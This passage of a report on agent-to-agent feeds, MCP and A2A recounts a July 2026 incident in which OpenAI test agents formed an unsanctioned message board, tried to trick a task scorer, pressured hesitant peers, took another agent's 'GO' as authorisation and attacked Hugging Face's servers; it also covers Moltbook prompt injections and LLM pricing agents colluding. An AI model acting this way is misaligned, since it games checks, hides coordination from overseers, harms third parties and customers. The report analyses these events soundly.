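Spending limits on each instance can add up to a high limit for the group. Under the earlier cap of $20,000 a day, twelve instances can together spend $240,000 a day, and one note about a coming shortage could lead all of them to order within the hour. The ordering software should also cap the total. If two companies run the instances, neither company's software can track the total unless the companies agree to share their spending figures.

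### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other began exchanging messages, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

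Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. The board was on an internal service that the agents used to install software. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

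The board began with a request for help on a task that had no valid solution. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most agents that joined were probably stuck too. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

Much of the agents' joint work was trying to trick the program that scored the tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about that program. They ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders handling an outage in early July didn't recognise its significance. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a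 week after it ended.

### What the message board contributed

METR concludes that the board was critical because it let agents share discoveries and credentials and coordinate complicated operations. The group reached several milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. For example, an agent that had nearly used up its budget could run an experiment likely to ruin its own task, and the others could learn from the result. Some agents recruited others for these experiments and pressured those that hesitated.

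One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined.

The group was also badly wrong about the scoring program. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They had read in ExploitGym's paper that a scorer would also check how an agent obtained its flag, so many spent days looking for a way around that check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include. Hundreds of agents repeated the paper's claim, but together they had no more evidence for it than a single agent that had read the paper.

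The agents did correct some other mistakes. When their computing environments kept resetting, one agent suggested a lack of memory as the cause. Others reported resets without heavy memory use, and the idea lost support. The agents could observe the resets directly, whereas they had very little direct evidence about the scorer.

METR couldn't determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period METR studied. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol was one of the models involved. METR warns that Sol made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The figures for messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the account of how well the agents worked together.

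### How much applies to an authorised federation

OpenAI trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool and doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. It believes the improvised channels resulted from this training. In July, agents with unrelated tasks found one another and began to adopt each other's goals.

OpenAI operated all the agents and had no rules for the board, which it hadn't intended to exist, so this wasn't a federation. The agents also worked under unusual conditions, with some impossible tasks, very large budgets and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. In later tests, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Connected purchasing agents would normally have achievable tasks, and their operators could read the messages. The 700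 of 1,200 agents that joined an attack are therefore weak evidence of how often purchasing agents would misbehave.

In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because its task didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to give it.

Signatures wouldn't have solved this. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents started signing some messages. At least 19 published public keys, and together they signed 429 messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had the right to approve anything. The purchasing firm's harness should likewise accept approval only from the firm's own buyers, even if a message from the sister company's agent has a valid signature.

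Some agents refused to take part. Others rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access because they considered it social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). These objections stopped particular actions, but the attack continued without the agents that refused.

Operators also need to look for channels they didn't set up. Suppose the purchasing firm and the sister company forbid their agents to exchange prices, but both agents can read and write to a notes field in the supplier's ordering system. The agents could then exchange prices there. To enforce the ban, the companies have to check the official feed and every service that both agents can write to.

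### Moltbook as an open feed

Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened in late January 2026 with far looser rules than a federation between two companies. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. Many of the agents used a framework called OpenClaw, which woke them every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. This resembles a subscription by polling, except that the subscriber receives text from thousands of unvetted accounts.

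Screenshots soon spread showing agents founding a religion, declaring hostility to humanity and apparently inventing a private language. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found the site's database unsecured and traced those agents to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 per account. The news outlet 404 Media found that the exposed system also let people post as any agent.

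Far fewer agents were active than the site's total suggested. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and found 34,905 authors. A later version of the homepage, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), listed more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts. If those rounded counts were right, at least about 1.3 million agents had no posts on the site.

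Researchers also disagreed about how much people controlled the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account were weak or absent.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate human involvement. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same mean but give 1.5.

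Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which he classes as human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. He also traced six widely reported phenomena, including the religion and the hostile manifestos, and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

The 15.3% may be too low. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has the same chance *p* of posting each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*), so an agent that posts on one waking in five has a coefficient of 0.89 without any human involvement. To get below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three wakings in four. This kind of skipping can't produce a coefficient above 1, but a technical fault or a change of schedule could.

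Li also used a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook to test the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. But owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the difference may partly reflect which owners were paying attention. There is strong evidence that people had a large influence on Moltbook, but weaker evidence of how many agents they directed.

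### Influence and leaks on Moltbook

The agents had few real conversations. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents commented back far less often than people do on social networks. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, and their timing suggested a single controller. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the activity may be a superficial imitation of human behaviour online, but leaves open whether agents have a different kind of social behaviour.

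Studies of how agents influence one another reached different conclusions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that agents adapted little to one another and had little lasting influence. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of particular communities. Both findings could be true if agents adjust to what the forum rewards without learning much from individual replies. The site also guided agents through its instruction file, and according to Li, posts that followed the file's suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts.

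The security failures are better established. Brach and colleagues found API keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in agents' public posts. Simula Research Laboratory, cited by Li, found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content it examined. An agent that read Moltbook while holding its owner's passwords therefore faced attempts to extract them and could post them publicly.

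Brach and colleagues also tested whether Moltbook posts would be especially harmful as training data. When they trained a Qwen model on the posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. Training the same model on a similar amount of Reddit posts reduced the score to between 20.9% and 21.4%, so most of the fall can't be due to agents having written the posts.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

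### When rivals' agents share prices

A closed feed between competing companies could be more useful to them than Moltbook, but it could also harm their customers. Suppose two firms each sell hospitals 1,000 boxes of gloves a day at $8 a box. Each box costs them $6, so each firm earns $2,000 a day. If one firm cuts its price to $7.50 and wins all the orders, it earns $3,000 a day until the other matches the cut, and then each earns $1,500 a day.

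If the rival takes a week to notice, the first firm gains $7,000 before its profit falls. If the rival's agent receives the new price and matches it within five minutes, the first firm gains only about $3.50 and loses the same amount over the next ten minutes. Neither firm then has much reason to cut its price, even if their agents have never agreed on one. Sharing stock levels can have a similar effect, because a firm whose agent learns that its rival has run out of gloves can raise its price to hospitals that have no other supplier.

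Language-model agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices as competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents could see earlier prices and leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't talk to each other and weren't told to collude. Their prices still settled above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt warned against undermining profits than when it mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a competitor. The agents' notes suggested that they avoided price cuts partly to avoid a price war.

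Agrawal and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message each other, though the tendency varied between models. Both experiments used simple markets with few sellers, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The results show that collusion can arise without an instruction to collude, but they can't be used to predict how much hospitals would overpay for gloves.

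The purchasing firm and its sister company are less likely to have a legal problem, because competition law in the US and the EU generally treats companies wholly owned by one parent as a single business. This treatment may not apply if an outside investor owns part of the sister company. True rivals can break the law by exchanging planned prices, even without an explicit agreement to fix them.

Rivals can also exchange information through a vendor without contacting each other. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using private data it collected from them. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using rivals' private data when it recommends rents, and from training on such data until it is at least 12 months old. A vendor that pooled notes from rival firms' purchasing agents could put its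 customers in a similar position.

Rivals can still share some information with less risk, such as news of a product recall or a port closure. If they want to share stock figures, they could use old totals from many firms and keep those totals away from any instance that sets prices. If an average covers only two firms, each can work out the other's figure by doubling the average and subtracting its own.

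## Setting standards while the ecosystem is young

Firms that want to read each other's feeds need a common format. MCP appeared in November 2024 and A2A in April 2025, and both have since changed in ways that broke working software. Some engineers want to settle the rules now, before firms build thousands of incompatible connections. Others want to wait until agents' needs are clearer.

### The case for agreeing early

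The argument for early common standards has three premises:

1. Without a shared protocol, every pair of systems needs its own connection, so connections multiply much faster than systems.
2. With a shared protocol, each system does most of the work once.
3. Security fixes then spread faster, because everyone uses the same few libraries.

If *n* systems all connect to each other, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that before A2A, developers had to write new code for every pairing of agents built on different frameworks.

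But real systems don't all connect to each other. If each of 100 systems has three partners, there are only 150 connections. The companies that Reid and colleagues spoke to rarely connected their agents by design. In The Information's *Panel Recap* of a 2025 discussion, Jesse Zhang, who runs the customer-support company Decagon, said that most multi-agent projects were still pilots and that agents mostly coordinated through ordinary APIs.

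The number of connections per system therefore matters more than the number of systems. Suppose a custom connection takes 10 days of work, while a shared protocol takes 15 days per system, plus 2 days per connection for logins and testing. Each connection serves two systems, so a system with *d* connections accounts for 5*d* days of custom work, or 15 + *d* days with the protocol. The protocol takes less work for systems with four or more connections. The purchasing firm, with three feeds, would need slightly less work with custom code (15 days against 18). If a new version of the protocol later requires another 5 days of work per system, the break-even point rises from just under four connections to five.

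These figures are only illustrative. Ready-made libraries make MCP much easier to adopt than they suggest, though coding agents have made custom connections easier to build too. The saving in work is clearest for a publisher with many different subscribers. *The next generation of MCP* (Carey, 2026) quotes Tom Moor of Linear, a project-management tool, who says his company built one MCP server and avoided building hundreds of integrations. Carey writes for Cloudflare, which sells hosting for such servers, but Moor's claim is believable because Linear's customers use many different AI clients.

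The July 2026 specification addresses a weakness that sometimes lets an attacker who runs one login server trick a client into handing over a code that a different server issued. Login servers should now put their name in each response, and a client must compare it with the expected server's name. One change to each official library can protect every client that updates. But the specification only recommends that login servers include the name, and a client can't check a name it doesn't receive, so McCaffrey (2026) slightly overstates the fix in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* by claiming that it closes an entire class of attacks.

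### The case for waiting

Opponents of early standards argue that early choices persist, that nobody yet knows what agents will need, and that a flaw in a shared design affects everyone who uses it.

MCP's history is good evidence that its designers didn't know what agents would need. They first built the protocol for programs on one computer and later extended its long-lived connections to the web, where these became expensive to run. The November 2025 version added an identifier to requests for information from a user, and the next version removed it eight months later. A2A has had the same trouble. Version 1.0 dropped a field that identified each object's type and changed status names such as "working" to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, which, as Ghumare points out, affected every parser developers had written.

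Waiting would not necessarily have helped. The March roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) argues that some gaps show up only in production, and the protocol's maintainers "ship an experimental version, gather production feedback, and iterate". That is a fair defence of the early work on long-running tasks but a weaker one of sessions, because web engineers had for more than 20 years preferred servers that keep no session state.

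MCP's early choices haven't persisted so far, because the maintainers have been willing to make breaking changes. One exception is HTTP+SSE, an old way of connecting to remote servers, which they deprecated in March 2025 but which is still in the specification. Such changes get harder to make as use grows. *Ungovernable By Definition* (2026) gives 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits by early 2026. ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026) reports that downloads of the best-supported kits were approaching 500 million a month by September. The two counts may not cover the same kits, and one developer's automated builds can produce many downloads, but a breaking change in 2027 will probably affect far more software than one in 2025 did.

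Shared code can also spread a flaw. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a bug in mcp-remote, a program that links local AI applications to remote MCP servers. A malicious server could run commands on the user's computer by sending the program a crafted login address. Users had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times. Both sides can cite this case, because the bug was in one popular program rather than in MCP itself, and a single update fixed it.

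### What MCP adopted and took back

| Feature | Adopted | Status since July 2026 | Replacement | Who has most of the extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | March 2025 | Removed | Identifiers that the client sends back with each call | Developers of servers that remember earlier calls |
| `resources/subscribe` | November 2024 | Replaced | `subscriptions/listen` | Developers on both sides |
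| Stream redelivery | March 2025 | Removed | None in the core protocol | Subscribers |
| Sampling | November 2024 | Deprecated | The server calls a model provider directly | Server operators |
| Dynamic client registration | March 2025 | Deprecated | Client ID Metadata Documents | Client developers and login-server operators |

The Model Context Protocol changelog lists the replacements but gives few of the reasons for them. Carey explains the problem with sessions from a hosting company's point of view. If a supplier runs four copies of its server and one of them holds the purchasing agent's session, every later request has to reach that copy. When the supplier updates or shuts down that copy, it has to move the session or break it, even though most exchanges never needed one.

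A server that needs to remember something now gives the client an identifier. For example, if the purchasing agent builds up an order over several calls, it sends the same order number each time. The model supplies that number like any other argument, so the server has to check that the order belongs to the caller. Otherwise a planted instruction could lead the agent to change someone else's order.

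The first subscription method had a similar weakness. A client subscribed in one request and received notices on a separate stream, so the server had to store the subscription. With `subscriptions/listen`, the subscription lasts only as long as the request stays open, and the server doesn't need to store it afterward.

Redelivery required servers to keep messages they had already sent and make them available to whichever copy of the server the client reached next. Dropping redelivery spared publishers this work, but subscribers must now recover from broken connections themselves unless both sides adopt the Events Extension.

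Sampling let a server request text from the client's model. The supplier's server could have used the purchasing firm's model to summarise a delivery problem, and the purchasing firm would have paid for the tokens. Now the supplier needs its own account with a model provider and has to pay for the tokens itself. Few clients supported sampling, which is probably part of the reason it was dropped. It also relied on the server sending requests over an open stream, which doesn't fit the new design well.

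Under dynamic client registration, a client registers itself with each login server, and each server has to store a record of every client. A Client ID Metadata Document describes the client at a web address that also serves as the client's ID, so any login server can fetch it without storing a registration. Client developers have to publish the document, and login servers have to add support for reading it. Carey expects dynamic client registration to disappear after summer 2027.

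How much work the move took depended heavily on what a server did. Cloudflare's new software accepts both the July protocol and requests from older clients that don't use sessions, so most clients can reconnect unchanged. Servers that rely on sessions have to run an old and a new version side by side until the old sessions end. David Cramer of Sentry told Cloudflare that his company switched before the specification was final without breaking anything. However, a launch post is unlikely to report bad migrations, and Carey gives no figures for the hours developers spent. Cloudflare did endorse a change that made one of its own tools for stateful MCP servers unnecessary, but it also sells the simpler hosting that replaces that tool.

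### Extensions, notice and a fixed calendar

The maintainers now have three remedies for this kind of disruption. They can try new features as optional extensions, they must keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, and they plan to release new versions on a fixed schedule.

In *Extensions*, Alexander (2025) explains that the idea behind the extensions framework is to start simple and refine it with experience. Alexander, who also drafted the Events design as pja-ant, made extensions optional for libraries, which can fully conform to MCP without supporting any.

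This keeps the core protocol small but brings back some of the compatibility problem. If 60% of publishers and 60% of subscribers support an extension, and the two are independent, only 36% of publisher-subscriber pairs can use it. The purchasing firm needs webhooks and replay, which are both in the optional Events Extension.

The twelve-month deprecation window is an improvement. McCaffrey, an MCP maintainer who works at Microsoft, argues that large companies can't tolerate silent breakages. But the policy came in the same release that removed sessions and redelivery, so neither feature had a twelve-month deprecation period. The policy also covers only how long a feature stays in the specification, so a publisher can stop supporting an old feature sooner unless its contract with the subscriber forbids this.

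According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, the next version is due on 30 March 2027 instead of in December 2026, and later versions should follow every six months. Proposals must be final by the freeze in mid-January, two and a half months before the release. Features deprecated in July 2026 can't be removed from the specification before July 2027, so the first planned release that could drop them is in September 2027.

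In March 2026 the maintainers had moved away from planning by release because they thought it implied more predictability than open standards usually have. They have since changed their minds, which should help firms that need to budget for upgrades. But the protocol will still change. The maintainers plan to redesign how tools return results, because a server can currently send the same output in two forms. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the August roadmap explains that a server's developer can't know which form a given client will show to the model. A supplier that writes a stock tool today will probably have to revise it.

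### Email's late signatures

Email came into wide use without an important check. Its basic sending protocol, published in 1982, gave a receiving server no way to verify the sender's address. Three additions to deal with this came more than twenty years later. SPF, in 2006, let a domain list the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM, in 2007, let a domain sign its mail. DMARC, published as a specification in 2015 after some years of use, let a domain tell receivers what to do with mail that failed these checks.

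By then people relied on forwarding and mailing lists, which the checks disrupted. A forwarded message comes from a server that isn't on the original domain's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the signature. When Yahoo asked receivers in April 2014 to reject mail that failed its checks, mailing lists around the world stopped delivering many of their Yahoo members' posts. Google and Yahoo began requiring all three measures from bulk senders in February 2024, 42 years after the original protocol.

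Email's history only partly supports the case for building in security early. In 1982 there was no practical way to distribute keys to every mail server. Email also spread partly because any server could send mail to any other, so a stricter protocol might have lost to a looser one.

Agent protocols start in a better position than email did, since most business agents already log in and webhook events carry signatures. But the protocols lack a dependable record of where content came from. If publishers leave that record out for ten years, subscribers won't be able to reject messages that lack it without losing most of their feeds. A few large buyers could require it much sooner, as Google and Yahoo eventually did with sender authentication for email.

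### Who governs the two protocols

At the end of 2026, MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic donated MCP to it in December 2025, as the Model Context Protocol blog announced. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with a steering committee that included Cisco, AWS, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

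The foundation doesn't make detailed design decisions for either protocol. MCP's core maintainers have the final say on its specification, though they now let working groups sort proposals in their own areas. The lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, works at Anthropic. A2A Protocol describes the shared foundation as protection against control by a single vendor. The foundation does make it harder for one company to take a protocol private, but a firm that can't spare staff for working groups will have little influence on either design.

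The protocols themselves aren't merging. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page lists A2A as a separate project. A2A's backers still distinguish MCP, which they call vertical because it connects agents to tools, from A2A, which they call horizontal because it connects agents to other agents. On The Information's panel, Rao Surapaneni of Google said that MCP works well for a department that has full access to its data and tools, and that A2A is for work that crosses ownership boundaries. The division is less clear now that MCP has tasks and event feeds. For now, the purchasing firm should expect to support both, using MCP for feeds and A2A for quotes.

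Vijoy Pandey of Cisco argued on the same panel that differences between systems help nobody, and that "the faster we converge on an architecture, the better it is for everyone." Cisco had helped found a competing framework, AGNTCY, and then joined A2A's steering committee.

### The IETF and other critics

Engineers at the IETF, which standardises much of the internet's technology, have considered taking up agent protocols too. Rosenberg and Jennings argued in 2025 that such protocols could become the next layer of the internet, above the web, and that designers must therefore take care over security, privacy and the harm that models' mistakes can cause. They criticised A2A for having no way to get a user's confirmation before an agent takes a consequential action. Their description of MCP as a protocol for use within one computer is now out of date.

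Yao and Liu (2026) argue in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* that current protocols handle basic access to tools and messages but lack the foundations for open use at internet scale. Hood (2026) objects in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* that MCP and A2A assume HTTP, the web's transport protocol, which can't distinguish agents' traffic from people's. Each draft proposes an alternative, so neither is a neutral assessment.

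In January 2026 the proposed plan for an IETF working group was to start from existing protocols such as A2A (Raggett, 2026). By July the proposers wanted to add a layer beneath MCP and A2A to manage sessions. They presented this proposal in Vienna on 23 July, five days before MCP's new specification removed sessions.

According to the IETF's draft minutes (2026), 154 people at the meeting supported forming a working group and 51 opposed it in a non-binding show of hands. But in similar polls, only 38 thought the proposed scope was right, while 124 didn't. The chairs also asked whether people would implement the resulting protocols, and 42 said yes, 28 said no and 40 had no opinion.

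The objections were mostly about timing and need. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting for someone else to prove that agents can pass complicated permissions around safely, and then filling the gaps. Santosh Pallagatti asked why MCP and A2A, which already manage context at scale, would rebuild themselves on a new layer. Suhas Nandakumar in effect answered these objections by describing dozens of frameworks with their own transports and an "n-squared" problem of custom code. Rosenberg saw MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed, but it could equally be evidence that most agents can do without sessions. Brian Trammell's proposal to find the smallest set of features that agents need and existing protocols lack seems the most useful. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* proposal relies on people who belong to both communities to coordinate the work, and an MCP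 maintainer had already suggested changes to the group's charter.

*Ungovernable By Definition* objects instead that Anthropic and Google kept no authority over how adopters use their protocols, because they let anyone adopt them without a licence or certification. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched agent platforms that support MCP but otherwise have almost nothing in common. The protocols' supporters consider this a success because competitors' systems can connect. The critic is right that a protocol can't make its users behave well. The foundation's new certificate won't change this, since it tests people's knowledge of MCP without inspecting their software.

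### A protocol gives no right of access

Even if the supplier's agent supports every feature of MCP and A2A, the purchasing firm still needs permission to use it. Rosenberg and Jennings expect most agents to need an established relationship before they can connect. Better identity checks don't remove that need. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* describes a system that ties each agent to a domain its operator controls but lets the receiving service decide what the agent may do.

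A subscriber may face limits on how it uses the outputs it receives. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build competing products. The purchasing agent can read a news summary and order gloves without breaking such a rule. Training a model on a year of summaries and selling that model to other firms might break it, if the news vendor's contract passes the restriction on. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so a publisher that wants the rule to apply to everyone who receives its outputs has to require each subscriber to impose it on the next.

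Platforms also limit agents directly. In May 2025, Slack banned bulk export of messages through its API and the use of that data to train language models. It also limited many outside commercial apps to one request per minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. Under such limits, an app can follow every technical standard and still be too slow to supply a useful feed.

A user's permission may not be enough either. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped from customers' accounts, alleging that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent was acting for the customer and should have the same access as the customer. The purchasing firm should get permission from the platform as well as from its own buyer before it builds a feed on a website that doesn't offer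 one.

### OpenAI and Cursor

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought, and proposed 12 November as the final date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the company said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It cited the conduct of Twitter and xAI, which are both now part of SpaceX. It accused Twitter of breaking an earlier contract and pointed to Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

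The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided, and OpenAI would not supply new models in the meantime.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, and adds OpenAI's more capable Astra models. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of models and their outputs. Neither company has explained those protections, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI got what it wanted or preferred to keep a large customer.

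A subscriber to another agent's feed faces the same risk as Cursor, which was buying access to models. MCP's maintainers promise to keep a deprecated feature for at least twelve months, while Cursor had less than three months to prepare for losing a supplier. If a competitor of the glove supplier bought the purchasing firm, the supplier might want to end its stock feed too. The firm should find out what its contracts allow after a change of owner, how much notice it would get, and whether another publisher could replace the feed.

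### Who pays when a feed is wrong

US and EU law have no special rule for losses that one agent causes another through a subscription. Liability depends first on the contracts and then on general law.

Suppose the news product falsely reports that a manufacturer has recalled its gloves, and the purchasing agent spends $60,000 on substitutes before anyone notices. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the previous year's fees. If the news product costs $500 a month, the cap is $6,000, and the purchasing firm bears at least $54,000 of the loss. Many contracts also disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of AI outputs, in which case the firm may recover nothing.

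The firm will probably have to pay the sellers of the substitutes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in every US state except New York, allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system, unless the parties agree otherwise. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

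Courts have had less practice with mistakes. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led its software to accept trades with a firm called B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that doing so broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 knew of the mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote its trading software, because the program could only do what he had written. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody chose its response in advance.

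A publisher can be liable for what its AI tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger was a consumer with a small claim, though, and a business that signed a contract disclaiming accuracy would have a much weaker case.

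The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so a patient harmed by defective software might have a claim. The purchasing firm couldn't use them to recover the cost of a bad order. It is also unlikely to recover anything from the protocols' developers, because the Apache licence that covers A2A and MCP's official extensions disclaims warranties.

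At the IETF meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that an agent's credentials expire, but an audit is worthwhile only if someone can still identify who was responsible for the agent. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the proposed framework would record an agent's owner for legal purposes, and reported that the American Bar Association was interested. Until a standard requires such a record, the contract should name the company behind each agent and state who bears the loss from a false report, a late correction or a forged message.

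The firm also needs evidence of what it received. It should keep the original event, the time it arrived and the order that followed. It should also ask for public-key signatures, since a shared secret can't prove which company wrote a message.
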